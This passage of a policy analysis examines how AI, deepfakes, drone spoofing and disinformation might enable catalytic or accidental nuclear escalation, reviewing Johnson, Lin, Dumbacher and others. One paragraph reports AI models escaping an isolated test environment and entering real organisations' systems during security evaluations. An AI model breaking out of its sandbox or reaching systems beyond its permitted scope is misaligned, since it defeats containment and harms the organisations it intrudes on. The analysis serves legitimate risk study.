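In November 2024 Ukraine was sending Russian attack drones back into Russia and its ally Belarus by feeding them false satellite coordinates, a technique known as spoofing, according to a source close to Ukrainian military intelligence. Litnarovych's *Ukraine Sends Shahed Drones Back to Russia and Belarus Using Spoofing Technology* relays this account from the French newspaper Le Monde. Militarnyi's *In November, 66 Russian drones disappeared in Belarusian airspace* counts 151 drones over Belarus that month, of which 82 flew on to Russia or Ukraine, 66 vanished, and three were shot down by Belarusian air defences. No damage or casualties were reported.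 It is unknown how many of the 151 were there because of spoofing.

Further north, Ukrainian drones bound for Russian ports and refineries have ended up in NATO countries. Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026) reports that, by December 2026, 39 had entered Estonia's airspace and six had fallen on its territory. Ukraine had sent thousands of drones at targets near Estonia by then, so fewer than one in fifty strayed into the country. One stray drone hit a power station's chimney. Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026) lists similar incidents in Lithuania, Latvia and Finland, including a drone that struck an empty oil tank in Rezekne, Latvia.

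Neither case matches the scenario, in which an outsider turns one rival's weapon against the other. Over Belarus, Ukraine was defending itself, and the drones flew into the territory of Russia's ally, not its rival. In the Baltic, the suspected source of the interference was Russia, which is NATO's nuclear rival and not an outsider.

Throwing a drone off course is also much easier than controlling it. The hijacker in the 2019 argument has to hit a chosen site, and a plotter would not choose a chimney or an empty tank. There appears to be no public case of a third party taking over a state's autonomous weapon and striking a strategic target with it. Horowitz and colleagues mention an American RQ-170 stealth drone that crashed in Iran in 2011, but only to show that safeguards cannot always guarantee control. Long-range attack drones typically fly to coordinates set before launch, so most are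 not autonomous weapons in the strict sense. A drone that found its target with a camera would be harder to mislead with false satellite signals.

The break-in has a recent parallel in AI testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) then reported that its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during security exercises, and Anthropic later found a fourth incident. No state intended these intrusions, and none of the accounts mentions a weapon or a military network. No scholar appears to have linked them to nuclear escalation yet. But Horowitz and colleagues warned in 2019 that autonomous cyber tools might "stumble into" a rival's strategic networks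 during a crisis, which would be a form of accidental escalation.

### How governments responded

In the Baltic cases, governments could usually tell whose drone it was, but they found it harder to explain why it had come. A drone crashed in Lithuania on 23 March 2026, and the next day the prime minister confirmed that it was Ukrainian. On 11 November another entered Estonia after flying over Lithuania and Latvia, and three weeks later Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, still had no confirmed explanation.

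Accounts of the intent also differ. Ukraine's foreign ministry calls the diversions a deliberate Russian strategy, DW reports. An analysis by the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, attributes them to Russia's defensive jamming and spoofing. Herem says mistakes in setting the routes are also possible. A government with an hour to decide would probably know who owned the drone that hit it but not who had sent it there, and a catalytic plot depends on that gap.

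The countries where the drones landed did not treat them as Ukrainian attacks. Ukraine apologised to Finland and Estonia. Latvia summoned a Russian diplomat over two Ukrainian drones because they had entered from Russia. Its defence minister and prime minister resigned in the political crisis that followed. A Romanian jet destroyed a drone over Estonia in May. Sytas and Golubkova (2026) reported in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* that NATO scrambled jets and the authorities told residents to take shelter when at least four more drones strayed into the Baltic states in November.

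Russia's response was more threatening. Russian state media and social media accounts falsely claimed that the Baltic states had opened their airspace to Ukrainian attacks, according to BECID (2026), a Baltic centre that studies disinformation. In May Russia's ambassador to the United Nations warned that NATO membership would not protect Latvia from retaliation, Ynetnews reported. The Kremlin's spokesman added that the military was preparing a response, according to The Moscow Times (2026). The American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said he worried that such a dispute could "spark into something bigger", as quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Russia threatens NATO member Latvia with retaliation* (2026). There are no reports that Russia carried out the threat. Even the Belarusian military warned Latvia and Lithuania in May that a drone might be heading their way, Via Baltica reports.

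This restraint is some evidence against the idea that one misdirected weapon will set off a chain of retaliation. But restraint was far easier here than it would be in the 2019 scenario. NATO and Russia were not at war, the drones hit nothing of strategic value, and their owner was a friendly state that admitted the drones were its own. In the scenario, C is already fighting the drone's owner and has just lost part of its nuclear warning system. No government has yet had to respond to a hijacked weapon in those circumstances.

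## James Johnson's case that AI makes catalytic nuclear war more plausible

In the 2021 article that revived the idea of catalytic war, James Johnson argues that a third party can start such a war by manipulating the information and computer systems that two states rely on when they decide whether to use their own weapons. Unlike the hijackers imagined by Horowitz and colleagues, the third party doesn't have to take over a working weapon.

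### A plot without a bomb

The argument has five premises:

- Nuclear-armed states deter attack by being ready to retaliate. Anyone who can convince such a state that it is under attack, or soon will be, may therefore be able to set off a chain of retaliation.
- A group with no state behind it would find it extremely hard to steal or build a nuclear weapon.
- Hacking and deception can create the same belief without a weapon, and AI, drones and cyber tools make them cheaper.
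- Leaders in a crisis judge ambiguous evidence badly, and new technology gives them more of it.
- The threat of retaliation, which was the main Cold War reason for dismissing the idea, will not stop a group that wants chaos.

Johnson concludes that a catalytic plot is "fast becoming a more accessible and plausible alternative" to acquiring a nuclear weapon. According to Johnson, experts rate the chance that terrorists will steal nuclear material and set off a bomb as extremely low, so a catalytic plot could be more plausible than that and still be very unlikely.

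Johnson also defines catalytic war broadly, as any process by which an outsider draws two nuclear rivals into a war or widens or intensifies an existing confrontation. Outsiders could often inflame a crisis without bringing it near nuclear use. Evidence that they can inflame a crisis therefore fits this definition, but it does not show that they can cause a nuclear war.

The premise about motive has less support than the others. Johnson says the article is about the means available to such groups, not their goals. He concedes in the notes that starting a nuclear war would be a "sub-rational act" and that a scenario needs further assumptions to explain it. The main example of a group with the motive is al-Qaeda, which sought nuclear weapons and said it wanted to use them. A state that hired hackers to start a nuclear war would still have to fear retaliation if its victims found out.

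Johnson thinks attacking NC3 is currently beyond opportunistic or less sophisticated non-state groups, because they would need detailed knowledge of the particular system, its backups and its operators' procedures, and would have to rehearse. Missile submarines are not connected to the internet in any meaningful sense, although someone could plant malware while a boat is in the shipyard. He thinks it highly unlikely that non-state hackers could steal launch codes and send them to a submarine's commander. He expects AI to lower the skill such attacks require, mainly by making it easier to distort the information around a decision.

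He adds that an assessment of the threat must include two probabilities, which amounts to a simple product:

risk from an attempt = P(the attack works) × P(escalation, if it works)

Johnson doesn't estimate how many actors could carry out each kind of attack or how likely it is to start a war, but his notes suggest that the easier attacks are less dangerous. Almost anyone can plant a false story on social media, but it will probably not start a war. Breaking into a warning system would be far more dangerous, but few could do it. To raise the risk much, AI would have to enable more groups to break into warning systems or make false stories much more convincing.

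### Conditions that help the deceiver

Johnson lists four conditions in the article that make rivals easier to deceive: complex information, greater automation of NC3, disinformation, and more nuclear rivalries. His shorter version for the Modern War Institute includes only the first three.

Modern command systems collect more data than people can check. The US Air Force describes the problem as one of volume, velocity, variety and veracity: there is more data, it arrives faster and in more formats, and much of it is noise. Johnson argues that when reports multiply during a period of tension, analysts become more likely to see a hostile pattern in unrelated events. Basic probability illustrates the point. If each harmless report has a 1 per cent chance of looking suspicious, and the reports are independent, the chance that at least one of n reports looks suspicious is:

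1 − 0.99ⁿ

That is about 10 per cent for ten reports and 87 per cent for 200. But more data can also help analysts dismiss a false alarm, so the effect depends largely on whether they can check reports as fast as they receive them.

Automation is partly a response to this flood. Johnson says operators at NORAD, the North American command that watches for missile attacks, have less than three minutes to assess the first signs of one. Software can save them time, but it also exposes them to automation bias. Johnson expects automation to appeal most to authoritarian states that doubt their ability to launch a second strike, because it lets a small group keep control of the weapons. His best historical example is VRYAN, a Soviet program built to warn of an American surprise attack. Its input data was often biased, and its output deepened the Kremlin's fears without any tampering by outsiders.

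The article twice uses "Type II error" when discussing false alarms, defining it once as a false negative and once as a false positive. A false alarm is a Type I error, or false positive. The distinction matters because a catalytic plot depends on a false alarm, so evidence that AI systems miss real attacks would not support the argument.

Johnson's argument about disinformation relies mostly on examples. In 2014 residents of a Louisiana parish received a fake text message about a toxic leak. In 2016 Pakistan's defence minister made a nuclear threat in response to a false news story. In 2017 fake alerts ordered American military families to leave South Korea, and in 2019 thieves used AI to imitate an energy executive's voice. Johnson also quotes the computer scientist Hany Farid, who estimated that 100 to 1,000 times as many people work on manipulating content as on detecting it. The examples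 show that hoaxes reach their targets and that a minister can react to one in public. But Johnson reports no military action after any of them, and of the four, only the theft clearly depended on AI.

More nuclear rivalries give a plotter more pairs of states to choose from. Johnson adds that the victim of an attack would face strong public pressure to name a culprit quickly and would probably suspect the rival it was already quarrelling with.

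Johnson thinks these conditions reinforce one another. For example, false reports give overloaded analysts more data to sort, so the analysts rely more on software. If the software rates the false reports as credible, leaders may raise the alert level. The rival's analysts, who are just as overloaded, notice the alert and conclude that an attack is coming. Each step is plausible, but Johnson does not estimate how often any of them would occur.

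### How leaders misread a warning

Johnson's account of leaders draws on psychology, especially Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive judgement and slow, deliberate reasoning. People under pressure tend to rely on intuition. They give too much weight to the first thing they hear and to events that are recent or easy to remember, and they interpret ambiguous evidence to fit what they already believe. In a crisis, leaders may therefore see a rival's routine troop movements as threatening. An imperfect forgery can also deceive them if it matches what they already fear.

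There is good evidence that leaders and their staff misread information in a crisis. During the Suez crisis of 1956, officials may have misinterpreted warning data because they took unrelated and unconfirmed events for a single hostile pattern. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States took a false report of an imminent Soviet attack seriously and ignored a credible one. Neither crisis led to the use of a nuclear weapon, so these examples do not support the claim that leaders act on such mistakes by using nuclear weapons.

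The psychology does not always favour attack either. Johnson mentions that people readily accept information that lets them avoid an unpleasant choice. Starting a nuclear war is an extremely unpleasant choice, so the same tendency could make a leader look for reasons to think that a warning is false.

### The cyber false flag and the double-sided attack

The article illustrates the argument with four short fictional scenarios, three of which also appear in the essay. In all four, Johnson assumes that two nuclear-armed rivals are already in a crisis or a period of tension, that they lack information about each other, and that the attack is technically feasible now or will be soon. The scenarios can show what might follow from such an attack, but not that AI makes one feasible, because that is one of the assumptions.

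In the simplest scenario, a non-state group runs a deceptive cyber operation against States B and C. It might alter data, flood social media or send false signals. Neither state traces the operation to the group, and each blames the other. B concludes that C is about to attack, so it strikes first. C had planned no attack, so it sees B's strike as unprovoked and retaliates.

This is a double-sided attack, a false-flag operation against both rivals at once. Johnson credits the idea to a 2012 article by Herbert Lin on escalation in cyberspace. Attacking both rivals helps the plotter because neither victim believes the other's denials. If the group attacks only C, B knows of no attack and can answer C's accusations calmly. If it attacks both, B finds what looks like C's work in its own networks while C is accusing B of the same thing. Each state's precautions then look to the other like preparations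 for war.

But the plotter also takes a greater risk of exposure if the victims talk to each other. Suppose that each deception has probability p of surviving an investigation, and that the two investigations are independent. If B and C have no contact, the plot can still work as long as one of them stays deceived. If they compare evidence, exposing either deception may discredit both:

chance of success without contact = 1 − (1 − p)²

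chance of success if they compare evidence = p²

If p is 50 per cent, for example, the first result is 75 per cent and the second is 25 per cent. If the rivals have stopped talking, a double-sided attack is therefore more dangerous than a one-sided attack, but it is less dangerous if they have a working hotline.

The scenario depends most heavily on B's decision to strike first. Even if B were certain that C had hacked it, B could instead protest, retaliate in kind or put its forces on alert. Johnson argues that leaders in a crisis assume the worst and take less care to establish who was responsible. That explains why B might blame the wrong state, but not why it would start a war. Two of his notes come closer. In one, a state finds malware that can only spy, but fears that it could also disable early warning. The state might want to act before that happened. The other note reports that Russian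 strategists proposed treating an attack on early-warning systems as a sign of an imminent nuclear attack. The final version of Russia's doctrine left the proposal out.

AI contributes little to this plot. People were altering data and sending false signals long before modern AI, and Johnson says the operation would require experience in gathering intelligence and working covertly, but not particularly sophisticated technical skills, at least compared with building a bomb.

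### False reports of moving launchers

In the next scenario, a third party floods social media and crowdsourcing sites with false satellite images, 3D models and location data that seem to show C's mobile nuclear launchers on the move. B cannot tell whether the reports are true, comes under pressure to respond, and escalates. In the article, the pressure comes from the public, while in the version for the Modern War Institute it comes from military commanders, and B launches what it believes is a pre-emptive strike.

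Johnson presents this as an attack on early-warning systems, but the plotter does not interfere with any sensors. The plot works only if B fails to disprove the reports with its own satellites and intelligence. In support, Johnson points out that solid-fuel missiles show few signs of preparation and can launch quickly, so B would have little to look for and little time. This is a real difficulty, but a state that hopes to destroy mobile launchers needs to know where they are, and the sensors it uses to find them could also help it check the reports. A state without such sensors would be easier to deceive, but also less likely to destroy the launchers before they fired.

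Johnson accepts that the plot could fail. Software that detects AI fakes might expose the reports before they did severe damage, or C might reassure B through diplomats or a private channel. He replies that once a false story goes viral, neither people nor machines can easily stop it. This argument is stronger for public opinion than for governments, which can contact each other while the story is still spreading. The viral story would matter most if B's leaders believed the reassurance but felt unable to resist public anger.

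### The drone swarm and the leaked deepfake

In the scenario found only in the article, an insurgent group sponsored by C sends a swarm of small autonomous drones over B's territory to gather intelligence. B thinks insurgents could not have such technology, so it blames C and expects an attack. This is closer to inadvertent escalation than to a catalytic plot, since B is right that C is behind the drones and wrong only in taking them as a sign of an attack. It would become catalytic if A supplied the drones so that B would blame C.

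B's reasoning depends on insurgent groups being unable to get such drones. Johnson cites experts who expect terrorists and insurgents to field autonomous drones without a sponsor within two decades. As the drones spread, more groups will be able to stage the incident, but B will have less reason to assume a state is behind it.

The remaining scenario is much like the opening example of the forged video of B's generals. Here A's hackers leak the fake into C's AI-assisted intelligence system, and B escalates in turn because it fears that C will destroy its leadership. AI matters more in this scenario than in the cyber false flag because it both produces the forgery and helps C interpret it.

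The crucial step in Johnson's scenario is C's leaders deciding to act on a single video. For this he relies on the improving quality of fakes, the weakness of detection tools, and research suggesting that prior beliefs determine whether people accept a particular fake. The study he cites on prior beliefs examined Twitter discussions during tension over Korea in 2013, so it is evidence about the public rather than intelligence officers. Intelligence officers would ask who filmed a secret meeting of enemy commanders and how the recording reached them, so A would have to forge a believable source as well as the video.

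Johnson acknowledges that someone might detect the deception early, and that restraint by either side might prevent the disaster. He also points out that the scenario assumes B and C already see each other as adversaries. The shorter essay describes a variant in which a non-state group launches a propaganda campaign after a terrorist attack has already brought two rivals, such as India and Pakistan, into a crisis. This would be easier to arrange because the plotter does not have to create the crisis, but the plotter would have to wait for one.

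### Johnson's remedies

Johnson sorts his remedies into three groups:

- **Safer weapons and harder NC3.** States would improve their cyber defences, adopt software to detect deepfakes, and strengthen permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon.
- **Better control procedures.** These include backup sources of data and stronger codes for confirming orders.
- **Limits on the damage from errors.** States would train their staff, check alarms against independent sources, and exchange data with each other after accidents.

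Independent checks address the scenarios most directly, because each scenario depends on leaders drawing a false conclusion. Stronger locks and codes would do less, because they stop people without authority from launching a weapon, and in these scenarios the leaders themselves decide to escalate.

Some of the broader measures Johnson mentions could help more. If states took their missiles off high alert or stored warheads separately, leaders would have more time to discover a deception. Sharing intelligence would make a double-sided attack harder to sustain. He is less hopeful about a ban on hacking NC3, which would do little to restrain non-state groups. Adding backups also has a drawback by his own reasoning, since it makes the system more complex, which is one of the conditions he blames for the danger. Johnson accepts that technical solutions may create new weaknesses.

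### From the article to the book

Johnson's book *AI and the Bomb* appeared in 2023. Its last chapter before the conclusion is about catalytic war, according to the contents list at the bookseller Schweitzer Online. The central claim had barely changed since his 2021 article. *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), a review of the book in Arms Control Today, quotes his statement that a catalytic chain reaction is "fast becoming a more plausible scenario", which is almost word for word what he wrote in the article. The book also repeats the article's judgment that deterrence based on rational calculation looks "increasingly untenable".

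The review is full of praise and calls the book the most important in recent years on preventing nuclear war. It also points out that the theory implies a state could use AI to exploit other countries' nuclear arsenals without building its own. Modern Diplomacy's *AI and the Bomb* (2024) is also favourable and calls Johnson's proposals realistic and timely. Neither review tests how likely a third party would be to succeed.

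Arms Control Today records that Johnson uses "AI" as shorthand for a group of technologies that includes cyberspace, satellite navigation and 3D printing. This affects his whole argument, because evidence about hacking or social media can then count as evidence about AI. That makes it hard to tell how much of the danger would remain if AI stopped improving.

NTI's *Dr. James Johnson on How AI is Transforming Nuclear Deterrence* describes an October seminar on the book, where Johnson added a fourth group of remedies: strategic dialogue, confidence-building measures and possible arms control agreements on AI. He was also more optimistic, and argued that AI could improve safety and reduce human error.

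### The third party fades from view

The book opens with a different kind of war, which Johnson had already sketched in the essay *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* (2022). In the essay, a Taiwanese patrol boat sinks a Chinese uncrewed vessel in June 2025. Bots, deepfakes and false-flag operations inflame the crisis, but Johnson identifies no outsider who wants a war. China and the United States each consult an AI adviser, and each adviser interprets the other side's precautions as preparations for an attack. Less than an hour and a half after the collision, the American system recommends a limited nuclear strike. Johnson also writes in the essay that AI on its own is "unlikely to be a strategic game changer" and will probably reinforce the effects of other advanced weapons.

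Johnson (2025) gives a later version of the story in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, a policy note for an international commission on military AI. This version omits the deepfakes and false flags. The war now takes up to 48 hours to reach a nuclear exchange, and the cause is that Chinese and Taiwanese systems misread each other. In the note's other scenario, the AI on an American warship mistakes Chinese reconnaissance drones for an attack and destroys them, and China's systems then recommend a limited nuclear demonstration. Neither scenario involves a third party.

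Johnson had been developing this line of thought alongside the catalytic one. His other 2021 article on the subject, *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, covers the same topic as a separate chapter of the book. The later papers build more on that work than on the article on catalytic war.

The most recent of them concerns what he calls "synthetic foresight", the use of generative AI to simulate a rival's intentions and the course of a crisis. *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink* (Johnson, 2026) identifies three dangers. Leaders who repeatedly see simulations of unlikely wars may come to treat them as normal possibilities. The software may present a guess about the rival's intentions as a near-certainty. And each side may respond to its own forecasts in ways that make the other side's forecasts more alarming. In one fictional crisis, an American system puts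 the chance of Chinese missile strikes at 82 per cent. The United States raises its alert level, China's system then rates an American strike as likely, and the American system processes China's response as confirmation of its original forecast.

In 2021 Johnson warned of an outsider who deceives two states. In his 2026 article, the states' own software produces the false picture without anyone planting it. If Johnson is right, nuclear crises are becoming more dangerous, but third parties are not necessarily better able to cause them. The two dangers could still combine if a third party fed a few false indicators into a forecasting system. The system might turn them into a precise-looking prediction of attack, which leaders might trust more than the indicators themselves. Johnson does not develop that possibility in the 2026 article.

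The claim about outsiders has also not undergone the test that Johnson proposed. He ended the 2021 article by calling for wargames to find out whether his four conditions make people more likely to escalate. He recommends wargames again in his 2025 and 2026 papers, but illustrates his arguments there with fictional scenarios.

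## The argument that AI-made falsehoods raise nuclear risk

In Johnson's recent papers, leaders act on a false picture that nobody planted. Herbert Lin, the Stanford researcher whose 2012 article gave Johnson the idea of the double-sided attack, makes a broader argument that doesn't depend on a plotter either. In *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in March 2026, he argues that AI is corrupting the information that leaders, analysts and the public rely on, and that this could make nuclear escalation more likely. A hostile state might be behind some of the falsehoods, but pranksters, propagandists and faulty software could do similar damage.

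### From tweets to language models

The argument predates the AI to which it is now applied. In October 2017 the Stanley Foundation, an American policy organisation, asked specialists in nuclear weapons, political psychology and digital media how a nuclear crisis might unfold on social media. The session's title, "Three Tweets to Midnight", alludes to the Doomsday Clock, as Devon Terrill of the foundation explains in *The Stanley Foundation examines nuclear risk in a changing media ecosystem*. The resulting memo, the Stanley Foundation's *Three Tweets to Midnight* (2017), discusses how faster information, weakened journalism and new channels for disinformation might affect leaders' decisions. The published readout, the Stanley Center's *Three Tweets to Midnight*, adds that social media gives adversaries a public channel to national leaders, but acknowledges that much about its effect on conflict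 is unknown.

A book with the same title, edited by Harold Trinkunas, Lin and Benjamin Loehrke, followed in 2020. According to the Stanley Center (2020), it warns that social media adds to information overload and encourages "fast thinking". The editors' closing chapter, *What Can Be Done to Minimize the Effects*, begins with an August 2017 tweet in which President Trump declared military solutions "locked and loaded" in case North Korea acted unwisely. In polls taken near the height of the tension, 60 to 75 per cent of Americans worried about war with North Korea within six months.

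The tweet was genuine, and everyone knew who had written it, so the argument was always about genuine messages as well as false ones. The episode is mixed evidence of danger, because the two countries' leaders met in Singapore in June 2018 and no war followed.

Lin's 2026 essay is equally broad. He counts inflammatory statements, distractions and true but misleading information as corruption, along with outright lies. The main change since 2020 is in how people produce such material. Language models generate huge amounts of text, and AI increasingly supplies images and video too. The tools require little expertise, so more people can use them to mislead. In *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (2023), Byman, Gao and colleagues had already observed that nearly any party to a conflict could by then fake realistic recordings of its opponent's leaders.

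### Lin's four mechanisms

*Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat* (Drollette 2026) quotes Lin on four ways AI could raise the risk: by amplifying disinformation, overloading analysts, shortening the time for decisions, and exploiting weaknesses in the people and institutions of nuclear command.

Amplification means that a forger can tailor a falsehood to a particular audience and produce thousands of versions of it. In a passage reprinted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026), Lin goes further and writes that synthetic content shapes early assessments and crisis briefings, "often with more impact than traditional intelligence". This is the boldest claim in the argument, and the best-known deepfake of recent years does not support it. Ukrainians kept fighting after a March 2022 deepfake showed Volodymyr Zelensky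 telling them to put down their weapons.

Large numbers of fakes can also work against the forger. Suppose the chance that a rival is about to attack is 1 in 1,000. A certain kind of alarming video would appear 90 per cent of the time if an attack were coming, and 1 per cent of the time if it were not. By Bayes' rule, the chance of an attack once the video has appeared is:

(0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 8 per cent

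If AI makes such videos so common that one appears 30 per cent of the time when no attack is coming, the same calculation gives about 0.3 per cent. An analyst who knows how common the fakes are should find each one less alarming. Amplification is therefore most dangerous before people have adjusted to the fakes, or when a fake imitates a kind of evidence they still trust. Once people have adjusted, however, they will also find a genuine video of an army going home less convincing.

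AI-made falsehoods can also overload analysts, even if nobody believes them. Analysts have to treat a plausible lead as potentially meaningful until they have checked it. If 150 leads an hour reach an office that can check 100 (illustrative figures), 300 are waiting after six hours, and the one that matters may be among them. But AI can help with the checking. Agahi thinks it could improve how early-warning systems verify information. Lin (2025), in *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a talk to the Pugwash movement of scientists, says that AI's ability to combine large volumes of varied data could transform the monitoring of events, though he tempers this optimism. Nobody has measured whether AI adds more leads than it helps to check.

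The third mechanism is shorter decision time. Every extra minute that officers spend checking whether a warning is genuine leaves the leader one minute less to decide. In a slower crisis the deadline is mostly political, because a government wants to respond before a false story takes hold, and a determined leader can ignore that deadline. In the 2025 talk, Lin suggests that banning anti-satellite weapons and submarine missiles with low, fast trajectories might give leaders more time, which could also reduce the pressure to use AI.

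*AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) gives the fullest account of the psychological part of the fourth mechanism. Paul Slovic, a psychologist, studies "psychic numbing", the failure of people's feelings to keep pace with the number of victims. In a survey of nearly 3,000 American adults, 31.6 per cent preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians to continuing a ground war. When the expected toll was 2 million, 27.6 per cent still did. Nobody gave the respondents false information or used AI to influence them, so the result supports the claim that people can judge badly even when the facts are right, but it does not show that AI makes them judge worse.

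Lin's talk supports the institutional part of the argument with the "test tape" problem. In November 1979 data from a training exercise entered the live system at NORAD and looked like a massive Soviet attack. Lin argues that AI could not fix this kind of error, because recognising a test tape takes knowledge from outside the command system. He concludes that no state can isolate nuclear command from AI failures elsewhere, including corrupted information that reaches its decision-makers. The 1979 case supports only part of that conclusion, because staff exposed the error by checking satellite and radar data, which showed no missiles. False stories on social media would not have interfered with that check.

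### A NATO exercise that turns into a crisis

Lin illustrates the argument with three hypothetical scenarios. One concerns Taiwan, and another a confrontation between the United States and North Korea. In the third, a NATO exercise triggers a crisis in Europe, according to a summary in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026).

The premise has a precedent in Able Archer, a November 1983 exercise in which NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union placed some of its aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert, though historians still disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. Exercises are easy to misread because troops and headquarters practise what they would do in a war.

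Lin's four mechanisms could turn such an exercise into a crisis. In an illustrative case, NATO moves troops and aircraft into the Baltic states for an exercise it has announced. Fake videos appear online of crews loading nuclear bombs onto the aircraft, along with fake eyewitness accounts of closed borders and evacuated embassies. Russian analysts have to check hundreds of such items. They also have one true report, that a NATO headquarters has practised asking for permission to use nuclear weapons. With most of the checking unfinished, they tell their leaders that the evidence is mixed but worrying. The leaders already suspect NATO, so they send mobile missile launchers out of their garrisons as a precaution.

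NATO now has its own warning, and this one is accurate. Slovic and Lin describe a hypothetical exercise that starts at the same point. AI correctly detects mobile launchers on the move, and an official who is uncertain but worried thinks the movement may be preparation. No further falsehood is needed, because each side can now cite real activity by the other.

This version works without a third party, since people looking for attention or advertising money could have made the videos. A third party could enter only by making or spreading the fakes. If state A had produced the bomb-loading video to make Russia and NATO fight, the escalation would be catalytic. If nobody intended a clash, Russia's precaution would have led to inadvertent escalation. If Russia had made the video as a pretext, much as Polina Sinovets argues it used its "dirty bomb" allegations against Ukraine in 2022, the escalation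 would be deliberate.

The scenario's account of the alert is more convincing than its account of what follows. Moving Russian launchers out of garrison makes them harder to destroy, so the alert that alarms NATO also gives Russia less reason to fire early. NATO could also cancel the exercise, or either side could call the other.

### Dumbacher on phones and early warning

In *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, applies a similar argument to the American chain of command. Dumbacher starts with the president, who can order even a first strike without consulting anyone. President Trump sees deepfakes on his phone and sometimes reposts them. Dumbacher worries that deceiving a president for even a few minutes could be disastrous.

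She is also concerned about the officials who advise the president. If the warning system reports an attack, they try to confirm it from classified and unclassified sources, which may include satellite data on military sites, recent statements by foreign leaders, social media and foreign news. Officers, civil servants and political appointees then decide what to report to their superiors and how to present it. A deepfake could therefore influence the assessment even if the president never saw it. It might, for example, lead an American leader to mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an attack, or a Chinese live-fire exercise for an assault on an ally.

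Dumbacher's other worry, which involves neither deepfakes nor an outsider, is that the state's own warning software could give a false alarm of an attack. Real data would be scarce, as for the AI adviser that Geist and Lohn imagined, so engineers would have to train the software on missile tests, space-tracking data and synthetic data. She also fears automation bias among the president's advisers, and cites research that found it in people with average familiarity with AI, even on matters of national security.

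Dumbacher would keep AI out of early warning and nuclear command, except for simple tasks, cybersecurity and administration. She and Agahi therefore disagree about whether AI could make warnings more reliable. Dumbacher's case is stronger for software that interprets sensor data than for software that helps people check rumours, because there are plenty of examples of true and false rumours.

### A danger without a plotter

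In the strict sense, a catalytic war requires someone who wants the war, can stage the provocation and expects to escape blame. The danger Lin describes could arise without any such person, if at least one of very many falsehoods reached people who can escalate and affected what they do. These conditions are much easier to meet, so this danger could be more likely than a plot, even if a single random falsehood is far less dangerous than a planned deception.

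The remedies differ as well, because a threat to punish the culprit might deter a state from plotting but cannot prevent a chatbot's mistake. Dumbacher's proposals include labelling machine-made intelligence, as the agency that analyses American satellite imagery already does, and creating a hotline between Washington and Beijing.

The same breadth makes the argument hard to test. A simple model of the risk would be:

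dangerous episodes per year = falsehoods per year × chance that each one causes such an episode

AI has greatly increased the number of falsehoods. If it multiplied them by 1,000 and the share that cause dangerous episodes stayed the same, those episodes should be 1,000 times as frequent. The public record shows no increase near that size. Perhaps most new falsehoods are too trivial to matter, or people have become more suspicious, or governments keep the near misses secret. The argument is compatible with all of these explanations, and with almost any future crisis, since every crisis will contain some false or misleading information. Finding a deepfake in a crisis would not show that the deepfake made the crisis worse.

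Experiments could provide better evidence by giving false material to some decision-makers and not to others. Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, placed controlled deepfakes in a realistic NATO warfighting scenario to see how they affected experienced planners, according to Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military's deepfake weakness*. This design tests the argument more directly than another fictional scenario would, but the company has a commercial interest in finding a weakness, and operational planners do not decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

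### Do the falsehoods reach leaders?

Critics can object that nuclear-armed states do not go to war over social media posts. Their leaders have satellites, intercepted communications and spies, and staff who discard unreliable reports. In *Pyrite or Panic?*, a Carnegie Endowment study of deepfakes, Wilde (2025) makes the related argument that improved institutional backstops can help where digital ones fall short. If such institutions work, large numbers of fakes could mislead the public but not the people who command the weapons.

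One reply is that the public pressures leaders to respond even when the leaders know a story is false, as in Johnson's scenario of the moving launchers. In an interview with Jonathan Movroydis of the Hoover Institution, the 2020 book's editors discuss how social media can escalate small conflicts. But voters may also demand restraint, and pressure to respond is not pressure to use nuclear weapons. The reply is a better explanation of how a falsehood could start a crisis than of how it could lead to a nuclear strike.

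The stronger reply is that falsehoods get into the intelligence itself. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI in and around nuclear command may create false confidence in the information leaders receive. Dumbacher adds that leaders may trust their own eyes and devices over an intelligence assessment, so even an accurate classified report might not correct a false belief.

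The false report about the Chinese ship is the best evidence for this reply. A chatbot had misidentified the ship's cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's account that military planes were in the air and armed troops were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the report. The falsehood had passed through a military intelligence system despite that system's secrecy. A month before CNN broke the story, a special operations leader had warned that AI-enabled deception raises the chances of a large conflict, according to Tucker's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026).

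But the error in the ship report came from a tool the analyst chose to use, not from falsehoods in public debate. The case supports Dumbacher's worry about a state's own software more than Lin's about the wider information environment. It also supports the critics, because officials checked the report and called off the operation. They had time to check because a boarding can be delayed. Dumbacher would require a similar pause before a nuclear first strike so that intelligence staff could validate the information behind it. She argues that the United States can put accuracy before speed because its forces would survive to retaliate.

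## The sceptics' case that the added risk is small

Some scholars think leaders will be at least as careful with nuclear weapons as the officials who checked the report about the Chinese ship before anyone opened fire. Others think new technology matters less to nuclear war than the quarrels between states. These sceptics rely more on claims about politics and people than RAND's Complacents, who mostly doubted what AI could do.

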